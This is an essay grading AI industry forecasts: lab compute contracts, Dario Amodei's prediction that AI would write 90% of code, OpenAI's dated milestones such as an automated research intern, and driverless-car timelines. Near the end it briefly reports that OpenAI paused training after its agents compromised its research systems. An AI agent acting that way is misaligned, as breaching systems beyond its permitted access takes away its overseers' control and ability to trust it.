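The two kinds of plan also differ in what happens after a mistake. If a team designs for the model it expects in six months on the faster trend, but the slower trend is true, the ability it was counting on arrives nearly six months late. The team has wasted some work but can build something else in the meantime. A company that makes the same mistake over 36 months waits another 34, and if it has signed for data centres, it pays for them throughout the delay.

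Many contracts fall in between. According to PitchBook (2026), Anthropic rents more than 220,000 AI chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would total $45 billion, but the notice period would cost only $3.75 billion, so Anthropic can rent a large amount of computing power without having to forecast 2029 correctly.

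SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, can also take the chips back on the same terms. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. A supplier that has to build a new data centre is unlikely to offer such easy terms, since it could be left with an empty building. Someone has to bear the risk of a wrong forecast for as long as the building lasts. Commitments that look alike in a $3 trillion total can therefore carry very different risks, depending on who can leave and how much leaving would cost.

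### Whether spending reveals belief

People can say anything about superintelligence, so what executives buy may seem a better guide to their expectations than what they predict. Sceptics point out that OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT, a business with a run rate of about $3 billion according to 박, and ask why it would bother if AI were about to do nearly all intellectual work better than anyone alive.

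Patel put a sharper version to Amodei, saying he would happily buy $5 trillion worth of computing power to run a real country of geniuses. If established companies were slow to hire the geniuses, he argued, they could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Anthropic had told investors it expected to turn a profit from 2028, just when Amodei thought there might be the most to gain from reinvesting everything. Patel thought the caution was sensible, but only because he thought the geniuses were a long way off. He thought Amodei was behaving like someone who expected AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars.

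Amodei gave three answers. Nobody could supply computing power on the scale Patel had in mind, because it didn't exist. Extra spending on research brings diminishing returns once a company spends tens of billions a year. And the industry as a whole was building roughly what his forecast implied. By his estimate it would add 10–15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and that amount would about triple each year, reaching perhaps 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that is $1–1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3–4.5 trillion in 2029. His figures therefore reach the "multiple trillions" he claimed only in 2029, the later of the two years he named.

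The risk of ruin is a better defence of Amodei's restraint than any of these. Someone who sees a 50% chance of the geniuses arriving within three years, and isn't sure how soon they will earn money, should turn down a contract that would bankrupt the company if they came a year late. Someone who puts the chance at 90% might turn it down too, unless they would accept a 10% risk of losing everything. Amodei's restraint is consistent with his stated beliefs but also with much longer timelines, so it is weak evidence of which he holds. It does count as evidence against any claim to be certain of the date. Patel's suggestion that the geniuses could work on AI itself doesn't remove the problem, because the company would still have to pay rent on the data centres while they did.

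The adverts have a similar explanation. Training costs keep rising, so a laboratory that wants to build superintelligence must raise a great deal of money from investors. Most investors judge it by its revenue, which lags behind capability because customers take time to adopt what a model can already do. A laboratory that promises investors a share of online shopping and delivers it can raise the next round, while one that asks them to wait for superintelligence may not. Advertising also provides insurance in case progress stalls, and it costs little compared with a data centre.

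Forlini suggests that slower revenue growth may be one reason OpenAI was struggling in the autumn to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after it cut both the amount and the valuation it was asking for. This fits the account that investors follow revenue, but they might also have held back because they doubted OpenAI's forecasts, perhaps rightly.

Neither selling adverts nor building data centres settles whether a company believes in superintelligence. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft can rent the capacity to ordinary cloud customers, and Meta's chief financial officer said its investment supported "both our core business and emerging AI initiatives". A company may also spend because it fears what will happen if a rival is right. Amodei suspected that some competitors had never written down the calculation and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool".

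The most informative purchases would be ones that make sense only if very powerful AI arrives on time, such as fixed contracts far larger than current revenue growth could support, with no exit and no other tenant. The $1 trillion-a-year order would have been one, but Amodei declined to place it. Anthropic does state its expectations in its S-1. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. But most of the money committed would still buy something useful if that plan took ten years, provided the company survived long enough to use it.

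## Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025, Amodei made a much-quoted forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. That deadline has passed, and companies have since published enough figures to judge the forecast. People still disagree about how accurate it was, mostly because they interpret it differently.

### What Amodei said and left open

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. The institute's president had asked whether AI would let people do more or leave them idle on a basic income. Amodei picked programming as a field where AI was advancing especially fast. According to the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code"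 and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He then went further but hedged, saying that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

The first forecast was therefore for June to September 2025, and the second for March 2026. He gave no probability for either, and the second can't be scored because he said only that it "may" happen. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, choose its overall design and judge whether it was secure. By his account, most programmers could keep their jobs while AI wrote 90% of the code, at least until AI learned to do those tasks too.

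Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. His answer was about jobs, so the natural reading is everyone's, but he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. Three days later, Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported it as a forecast about everyone's code, and the caption under Amodei's photograph changed his "may" to "will".

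Amodei also did not say what counts as code. Programmers write many scripts that they run once and throw away, and they merge only some of their work into the shared codebase from which the company builds its products. Counting merged changes also differs from counting lines, because a one-line fix and a thousand-line feature each count as one change. If an engineer asks AI for 100 lines and rewrites 30 of them, AI has written either 70 lines or 100, depending on whether drafts count.

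"Is writing" suggests new code, but some of the figures people compared with the forecast also include existing code, so they change much more slowly. If a company with ten years of hand-written code had AI write every new line from today, kept adding code at the same pace and deleted nothing, AI's share of the total would take 90 years to reach 90%.

### The grades in September and October 2025

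The first assessments were harsh. In early September, a few days before the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast. Its answer began with an F and included estimates, based on industry surveys, that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production, where customers use it. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for either number. The founder of a startup that makes an AI data scientist told the same reporters that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote 90% of front-end code, the part of an app that users see, if AI drafts counted. He thought the share was much lower for back-end code.

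ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also judged the forecast a failure after six months. It cited Google's estimate that its AI-written share was more than 25% in November 2024, and Microsoft's estimate of 20–30% in April 2025. Both figures were out of date by September, but they would have had to triple within months to reach 90%. Microsoft's share of new code may also have been higher than its estimate, because its chief executive was describing the code "inside of our repos today", which sounds like existing code.

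Amodei defended the forecast by applying it to his own company. In September he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and complained that people thought he was wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams" and said the figure was not uniform.

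The most careful grading from that autumn is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. It relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. Redwood concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but roughly 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run only once.

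A made-up example shows how both figures can be right. An engineer merges 1,000 lines of code in a week, half of them written by AI. AI also writes 4,000 lines of scripts that she uses to test ideas and then deletes. AI has written 50% of her merged code and 90% of her code overall (4,500 of 5,000 lines).

Redwood thought most people would take the forecast to mean merged code, and judged that it had probably failed even for Anthropic. It read "three to six months" as a best guess of four and a half months, with roughly a 65% chance of success within six. A miss at 65% gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Redwood expected it to actually take 9–15 months. It was less worried by the miss than by Amodei's reluctance to admit it, and asked Anthropic to publish a properly defined figure somewhere more formal than an interview.

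### Anthropic's figures in 2026

By January 2026 some engineers had stopped writing code. Cherny, who had stopped in November, reported 22 sets of proposed changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as Roon also put his own share at 100%. Cherny said the share was "pretty much 100%" for the rest of Anthropic too, but *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson put it at 70–90%. Cherny seems to have overestimated how much of his colleagues' code was written by AI, even though he runs the product that writes it.

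Around the same time, Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He now called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" and listed progressively harder ones: 100% of lines, 90% of a software engineer's whole job (including testing features and writing memos), all of today's job, and a 90% fall in demand for engineers. Patel had also objected that the measure was weak, because compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, could already be said to write all the lines of software.

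Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. According to the paper, company leaders who had said 90% or more were including scripts and experimental code, much as Redwood had suspected. The 80% is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from other automatic tools.

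The original forecast was bold. According to the same document, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. A month later, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported in an amended S-1 that the share was over 90% in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). This is better evidence than a remark on stage, because a company can face lawsuits over false statements to investors. The filing refers to code "contributions", so it may not measure exactly the same thing as the May figure. If it does, Anthropic passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after Amodei forecast it would take three to six months. Redwood's forecast of 9–15 months was much closer, and may have been right if Anthropic's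 May figure was too low.

The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much human work AI has replaced, because it also rises when AI adds code without replacing any human work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had still written as much code themselves as in 2024 and Claude had written the rest, Claude's share would have been 87.5%. For the third quarter, the company reported more than 45 times the 2024 average, and the same calculation gives nearly 98%. Anthropic's engineers do type much less code than they used to, but readers can't tell that from the percentage alone.

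More code also doesn't necessarily mean faster work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research. In September 2026, when Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is a different measure, but it suggests that AI was still some way from the upper end of Amodei's scale.

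### Other companies and public code

Figures from outside the AI labs are fewer and older. In January 2026 Nolan compared Anthropic's numbers with about 30% at Microsoft, a figure from the previous April, and a similar figure at Salesforce. She also cited a study in *Science* of Python functions on GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, which found that AI had written about 29% of the functions from the United States and a smaller share elsewhere. That code was older than the article, because journals take months to publish.

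Cherny expected most of the industry to reach figures like Anthropic's "in the coming months", which implies that it hadn't done so by January. In June he said that large customers such as Salesforce and NASA were heading the same way, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*. He didn't say that they had reached those figures, and he has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells them the tool.

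The volume of code on GitHub is rougher evidence. Anthropic reports that programmers and their tools made about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, around fourteen times the 2025 rate. Even if people were still making as many commits by hand as programmers and tools together made in 2025, those would be only about 7% of the new total. AI agents probably made most of the rest.

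The commit count doesn't establish that AI wrote 93% of the world's code, because commits vary enormously in size and an agent may save its work in smaller steps than a person does. Some of the increase could also come from projects that nobody will ever use. Amodei's forecast might already be true of all new code taken together but false of the code that runs banks and hospitals, which the commit count doesn't measure separately.

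### Wrong or early

The table grades the 90% forecast under three readings. It counts delay from 10 September 2025, the latest date that Amodei's words allow.

| Reading | Evidence nearest the deadline | Later evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code at Anthropic | About 50% of merged lines (Redwood Research) | Over 80% in May 2026 (Anthropic), over 90% in September (Europa Press) | About 8–12 months |
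| Code at leading software companies | 20–30% at Microsoft, over 25% at Google, both from before the deadline (ITPro) | Large customers still "trending" towards Anthropic's level in June 2026 (Lichtenberg) | At least 9 months |
| All code | About 40%, or 20–25% in production (The Information) | Fourteenfold growth in GitHub commits by mid-2026 (Anthropic) | Unknown, but at least 4 months, going by Cherny's remark in January 2026 |

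The forecast missed its date under all three readings. Amodei emphasized the reading most favourable to him only when the deadline arrived. His audience had asked about jobs in general, and he gave no indication that his answer applied to a single company. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, publicly disagreed with him that week and said AI might write 20–30% of code. Krishna's estimate was much closer for the industry as a whole in September 2025.

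A year later, Krishna's number looked worse than Amodei's. Krishna had presented it as roughly how much code AI could write, because he thought AI was unsuited to many programming tasks, but Anthropic had far exceeded it. Someone planning a software company in March 2025 would have done better to believe Amodei and add a year than to believe Krishna. This is the best argument for calling Amodei's forecast early rather than wrong, since he foresaw that AI would go from writing almost no code to writing almost all of it, which did happen at his own company.

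But calling the forecast "early" is too generous unless there is a date after which it would count as wrong, because almost any prediction of progress can come true eventually. Amodei's forecast was wrong for a manager deciding whether to hire programmers. One who stopped hiring in March 2025, expecting AI to write nearly all the code by September, would have been short of staff for months.

His longer forecasts are harder to adjust. On the same evening, he predicted his "country of geniuses" within two to four years, with 70 or 80% confidence. If his code forecast was a year late because people take about a year to adopt a new tool, a three-year forecast might become four. If everything takes three or four times as long as he expects, as the code forecast roughly did at Anthropic, three years becomes nine to twelve. A single miss can't show which correction is right. The code forecast was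 also partly about deployment, while the "country of geniuses" forecast was mainly about capability.

### Anthropic as a sample of the industry

Amodei could see AI coding improve before almost anyone else, but he saw it at an unrepresentative company. Anthropic's engineers use Claude as heavily as they can, partly to learn how to get the most from it and partly to test their own product. Redwood notes that this raises the share of code AI writes without raising output by nearly as much. Anthropic was also only about four years old when Amodei made the forecast, so its engineers had little of the old, tangled code that large companies have built up over decades.

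Other companies have more reasons to adopt AI coding tools slowly. Amodei told Patel that a big firm has to get a new tool through legal, security and compliance checks, and that individual programmers and startups adopt one many months sooner. The bills also shock some customers. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% said they didn't trust the accuracy of AI's output.

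Most of these obstacles slow adoption without preventing it. Other companies can buy the same models and the same agent, so Anthropic's experience is evidence of what they could do later. That experience is a better guide for a startup writing a new app, with automatic tests to catch mistakes, than for a bank where few employees fully understand the payment system.

Forecasting a date from an early sign requires an estimate of how long wider adoption will take, and Anthropic's own history suggests that it can take a long time. By Cherny's estimate of 80–90%, the Claude Code team was already close to Amodei's number in May 2025, before the first of the two deadlines. The rest of the company had the same models, needed no procurement approval and had strong reasons to use its own product, but it did not pass 90% until some time between May and September 2026. If the rest of Anthropic needed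 a year or more to catch up, six months was unlikely to be enough for everyone else.

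## OpenAI's dated forecasts, from agents in 2025 to an automated researcher in 2028

OpenAI has made a series of dated forecasts, mostly through its chief executive, Sam Altman. By December 2026, there was enough evidence to grade three of them.

| Made | What would happen | Hedge | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The first AI agents join the workforce and materially change companies' output | "may see" | End of 2025 |
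| January 2025 | Someone develops AGI | "probably" | January 2029, when the US president's term ends |
| June 2025 | Systems can figure out novel insights | "will likely see" | End of 2026 |
| June 2025 | Robots can do tasks in the real world | "may see" | End of 2027 |
| September 2025 | Models do things that people cannot do | Altman would be "very surprised" otherwise | 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI has an intern-level AI research assistant | "plausible" | September 2026 |
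| October 2025 | OpenAI has "a legitimate AI researcher" | "plausible" | March 2028 |

"Likely" and "probably" commit Altman to a probability above 50%, and "very surprised" suggests about 90%. "May" and "plausible" commit him to almost nothing, but journalists tend to drop them. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quoted his sentence about agents accurately but opened by saying that agents "will" join the workforce.

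### Agents in 2025

Altman made the first forecast in *Reflections*, an essay dated 6 January 2025. Late that year, The Information recalled that executives at OpenAI and Salesforce had been calling 2025 "the year of agents".

OpenAI released Operator, a general computer-using agent, the same January. It used screenshots to read web pages, then clicked and typed, so in principle it could use any website. OpenAI reported that the model behind it completed 38% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work on which people complete about 72%. An agent that fails this often saves little time because someone has to watch it.

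By late 2025, software companies had pitched roughly seven types of agent for office work, according to The Information, but none was truly autonomous, and technology leaders were telling customers to expect less. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought an agent that could work like an employee was at least a decade away. Shopping agents also disappointed, and the State of AI Report marked its own forecast about them as a miss.

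Coding agents spread much faster, and by autumn AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged. But Anthropic was ahead even of OpenAI, whose median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August the median researcher there was using more than $600 worth a day.

One reason for the difference is that code is easier to check. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify (Pachocki, 2026). Automatic tests can check a program, but they can't determine whether a user will like the hotel an agent is about to book.

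Altman's January forecast was therefore partly right. The first agents joined the workforce in 2025 and changed the output of at least a few software companies, which is enough to satisfy his literal wording. Most readers probably expected agents in ordinary offices, and few arrived there. In June, *The Gentle Singularity*, also by Altman, described 2025 as the year of agents "that can do real cognitive work", but its only example was computer code. The forecast was a good guide for companies deciding whether to buy coding agents, but not for those planning to cut their accounts departments.

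### New mathematics in 2026

*The Gentle Singularity* also forecast that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights. Mathematics is the clearest test of this, because a proof is either valid or not, and experts know which problems are unsolved.

One such problem concerned matrices, which are grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly, including when they train AI. The school method for multiplying two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling the size multiplies the work by eight. Over decades, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the minimum is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For very large grids, then, doubling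 the size multiplies the work by about 4.8, and no method can do better. The AI can't have found this answer in its training data, since nobody had written it down and many experts believed a different one.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, describes how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so any proof had to contain something they had missed. The proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, because Alpöge guided the approach, though he also said that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove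 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Some of the year's other findings are harder to assess. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind the cryptography that protects the internet (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The companies told the US government but restricted access to the details, so most mathematicians can't judge how original the findings are.

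Altman's forecast came true weeks before its deadline. If "likely" meant 70%, its Brier score is 0.09. OpenAI's corporate forecast from the same year, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, was far too cautious. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones only in 2028 and beyond. The forecast was not strictly false, since an AI that makes large discoveries can also make small ones, but a mathematics department that relied on it would have prepared more than a year late.

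Forecasters elsewhere erred in the opposite direction. *2025 in AI predictions* grades about a dozen 2025 forecasts and finds that most overestimated progress, although people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to publish near-term predictions. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. His forecast failed and scores 0.36, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than eleven months after his deadline.

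### The research intern

OpenAI announced its two research milestones in an October 2025 livestream. Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and a real AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He also called the milestones internal goals that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach. The Information nevertheless described them as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki, who appeared alongside him.

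In March 2026 Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, for *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), that an intern was a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days. In an interview that The Transcript Desk transcribed in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*, he said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how precisely someone must specify the task. An intern could test a particular idea for improving a model. He did not expect a system that year to which he could say "Go solve alignment", meaning the problem of making AI do what people intend.

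On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition matches what Pachocki had said in the spring, so OpenAI didn't loosen it at the last moment.

OpenAI supported the claim mostly with figures on how much its researchers use agents. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less total time than the humans worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had much more computing power than in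 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

Figures on whether the agents succeeded are more relevant. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. It published a follow-up in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

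| Time a person would need | Done without human help in March 2026 | Done without human help in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers were running up bills of up to $23,000 a day.

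These numbers don't contradict the September claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. An agent that finishes about a third of one-day jobs unaided probably finishes fewer three-day jobs, but "can carry out" covers a system that completes one task in five with help as well as one that completes nine in ten.

Outside commentators focused on OpenAI's assessment of its own work. According to Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026), the company had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published its own assessment, and nobody outside could check the work. The article suggested watching whether better models arrive faster than before. That would be a useful sign of faster research, but more computing power could also cause it.

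Some independent evidence supports the intern forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from November, estimates that the best public models complete half of test tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. That is between three and four working days, about what OpenAI promised. Most of METR's tasks are in software and have checkable answers, while real research is often messier. But METR has no stake in the goal, and its estimate came within three months of the deadline. The intern forecast was probably right, though the definition was easy to meet.

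### How a goal differs from a forecast

OpenAI could make its forecast of an intern more likely to come true by spending money on building one. Altman called the two milestones the "core thrust of our research program". Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but that it gives priority to recursive self-improvement and automated work on alignment. Announcing a goal may also help, by attracting staff who want to work on it and by making managers reluctant to move computing power away from it.

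A company can also decide when it has met its own goal. OpenAI had eleven months to define "intern-level" while its agents improved. Depending on the definition it chose, it could probably have defended saying that they qualified in June or that they still fell short in December. OpenAI declared success in the month of the deadline. From outside, that would look the same whether the company had planned well or had timed the announcement to fit the date.

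For these reasons, a company meeting its own goal is mainly evidence that it can carry out its plans. The mathematics forecast is better evidence of Altman's foresight, because it covered the whole field and one of the results that fulfilled it came from a rival he doesn't control. He had a stake in that forecast too, since Pachocki says mathematics had long been OpenAI's "North Star" for improving its reasoning models, but OpenAI could not have made a failed proof valid by changing a definition.

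OpenAI could make its next goal easier to check by asking an outside evaluator, before the deadline, to choose, say, 50 research projects of a fixed length and keep them secret. The two would also agree beforehand on what proportion the system must complete and how much help it may have. OpenAI could still direct its money at the goal, but it could no longer decide for itself when it had met it.

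### From an intern in 2026 to a researcher in 2028

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI reports "strong progress" but says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output.

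Extending a trend in task length over the 18 months between the two deadlines gives some idea of what to expect. If the intern can handle three-day tasks and their length doubles every seven months, the system of March 2028 will handle tasks of about 18 working days. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, it will handle tasks of 96 working days, or more than four months. A researcher needs to be able to work on a problem for that long, but also has to choose a question worth four months of work. A task-length test can't measure this because the evaluator chooses the question. The 2028 goal is therefore much harder to judge than the intern goal, especially since its phrase "less human input" has no threshold.

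Willison (2026) suspected that recursive self-improvement had become OpenAI's "new AGI". If so, the company has replaced one vague milestone with another that is somewhat easier to observe. Altman had earlier forecast that someone would probably develop AGI during the current president's term, which ends in January 2029. Whether that forecast proves correct depends on which definition of AGI he had in mind. OpenAI's own definition refers to "most economically valuable work", so even a system that does the company's research might not qualify.

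### Robots by 2027 and superhuman AI by 2030

The robot forecast was not yet due in December 2026, and its wording will make it hard to grade. Robots had welded cars for decades and vacuumed floors for years before Altman forecast robots that do "tasks in the real world", so he presumably meant ones that can do many different jobs in unfamiliar places. Kahn reports Pachocki's concern that AI models increasingly help to command robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories, which is a step in that direction. But 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), a Chinese account of Altman's December interview, shows that whether robots were about to have their "ChatGPT moment" was still under discussion. A forecast that households would be able to buy such a robot by a given date could be checked.

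In September 2025, Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". This forecast is weaker than the headline of the Quiroz-Gutierrez article that quotes it, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. Chess programs already do something that people cannot, so a model could satisfy the forecast without being superintelligent.

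In the same interview, Altman said that within another couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans can't make on their own, and that this would start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence". Arguably AI passed this informal test in 2026, well ahead of his schedule. Passing it is impressive, but it is a poor test for superintelligence. Nobody can prove that mathematicians would never have found the exponent of matrix multiplication, and outside researchers re-proved the faster method once they knew it was possible. A system can also make such a discovery and still fail most coding tasks of a certain kind, as OpenAI's agents did that October.

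### "The eve of the singularity"

On 6 December 2026 the venture capital firm a16z released a podcast in which Altman said "We are on the eve of the singularity." Sanders explains the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand, and notes that it has no agreed threshold. Altman gave no date. It is also unclear whether he thinks the singularity has already begun. "On the eve" implies that it is still ahead, but eighteen months earlier *The Gentle Singularity* had begun by saying that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was already "past the event horizon".

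According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite accurately and people in 2020 could still roughly make out 2025, but that he could no longer say anything confident about 2029. That history is doubtful, because in *The Gentle Singularity* he had invited readers to imagine how something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, which assumes people then did not expect it. His uncertainty about 2029 is also in some tension with his forecasts for March 2028 and 2030, although someone can expect a particular technology by a date without knowing what the world will do with it. He did say that the direction of progress was certain and only the order of the discoveries was hard to predict.

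Few of these remarks could ever be checked. No measurement could establish that December 2026 was the eve of the singularity, because people disagree about what the singularity is. Altman expects the common cold to disappear, which doctors could one day confirm, but he set no deadline, so the forecast can never be proven wrong. He thinks GDP "may go down" even as life improves, which is consistent with GDP rising or falling. His uncertainty about 2029 is easier to test. He could write down probabilities for 20 or 30 specific events that year, and if he can't foresee it, his average Brier score should be no better than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% every time.

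OpenAI's March 2028 goal lacks a proper criterion, though the company could still add one. But Altman also used the interview to call for limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants the laboratories to agree on these limits. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer after its agents compromised its research systems. If it adopts such limits and has no automated researcher by March 2028, outsiders will need to know whether it couldn't build one or chose not to.

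## Driverless cars and Andrej Karpathy's decade for AI agents

People who doubt dates like OpenAI's 2028 often point to driverless cars. Prototypes drove well early on, executives promised products within two or three years, and the products took far longer. Andrej Karpathy saw this firsthand as Tesla's head of AI from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he argued that AI agents would follow a similar course and need about a decade before anyone could use them like a human colleague.

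### Elon Musk's promises for Tesla

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been setting dates for self-driving cars since at least 2013. The table gives a selection.

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's first taxi rides without a human monitor in the car came in January 2026 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls | It didn't |
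| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020, and about 2,000 registered in Texas by December 2026 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a Tesla employee in the car |
| January 2026 | Production of the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, starts in April | It started, very slowly |
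| January 2026 | Driverless Teslas in dozens of major cities by the end of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas by mid-November |

Musk often warned that regulators might hold him up, but they can't explain all of the missed forecasts. Tesla could have attempted the drive to New York with someone behind the wheel, for example. The forecasts that came true were mostly short-term ones about things Tesla controlled, such as the Cybercab forecast and Musk's promise in June 2025 that a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by the end of the month.

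No simple rule would have corrected Musk's dates, because the right correction kept changing. In December 2015 he forecast full self-driving in two years, and it took ten, so multiplying by five would have worked. In October 2024, after many forecasts that full self-driving was about a year away, he said Tesla would start unsupervised driving in Texas and California during 2025. Multiplying by five again would have given 2030, but Tesla missed the date in Texas by only a few weeks. In California its taxis still had safety drivers in November 2026.

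Some Tesla investors sued over Elon Musk's timelines. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has worked in AI and robotics since 1976, and his company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots to factories. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, many of them about driverless cars, and promised to grade them every New Year until 2050. He never changes the original wording. In the eighth update, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he also checked 20 forecasts that executives had made by about 2017. None of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true.

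Brooks dated most of his predictions "no earlier than" a given year. He thought driverless taxis would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was in five at the end of 2025 and passed ten during 2026. His prediction for 50 of the 100 biggest cities, no earlier than 2028, also looks likely to hold. But he expected a taxi that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within even part of one major city no earlier than 2032. By his own account, Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that. Brooks was far too pessimistic about when the technology would work in one place, but about right on how slowly it would spread.

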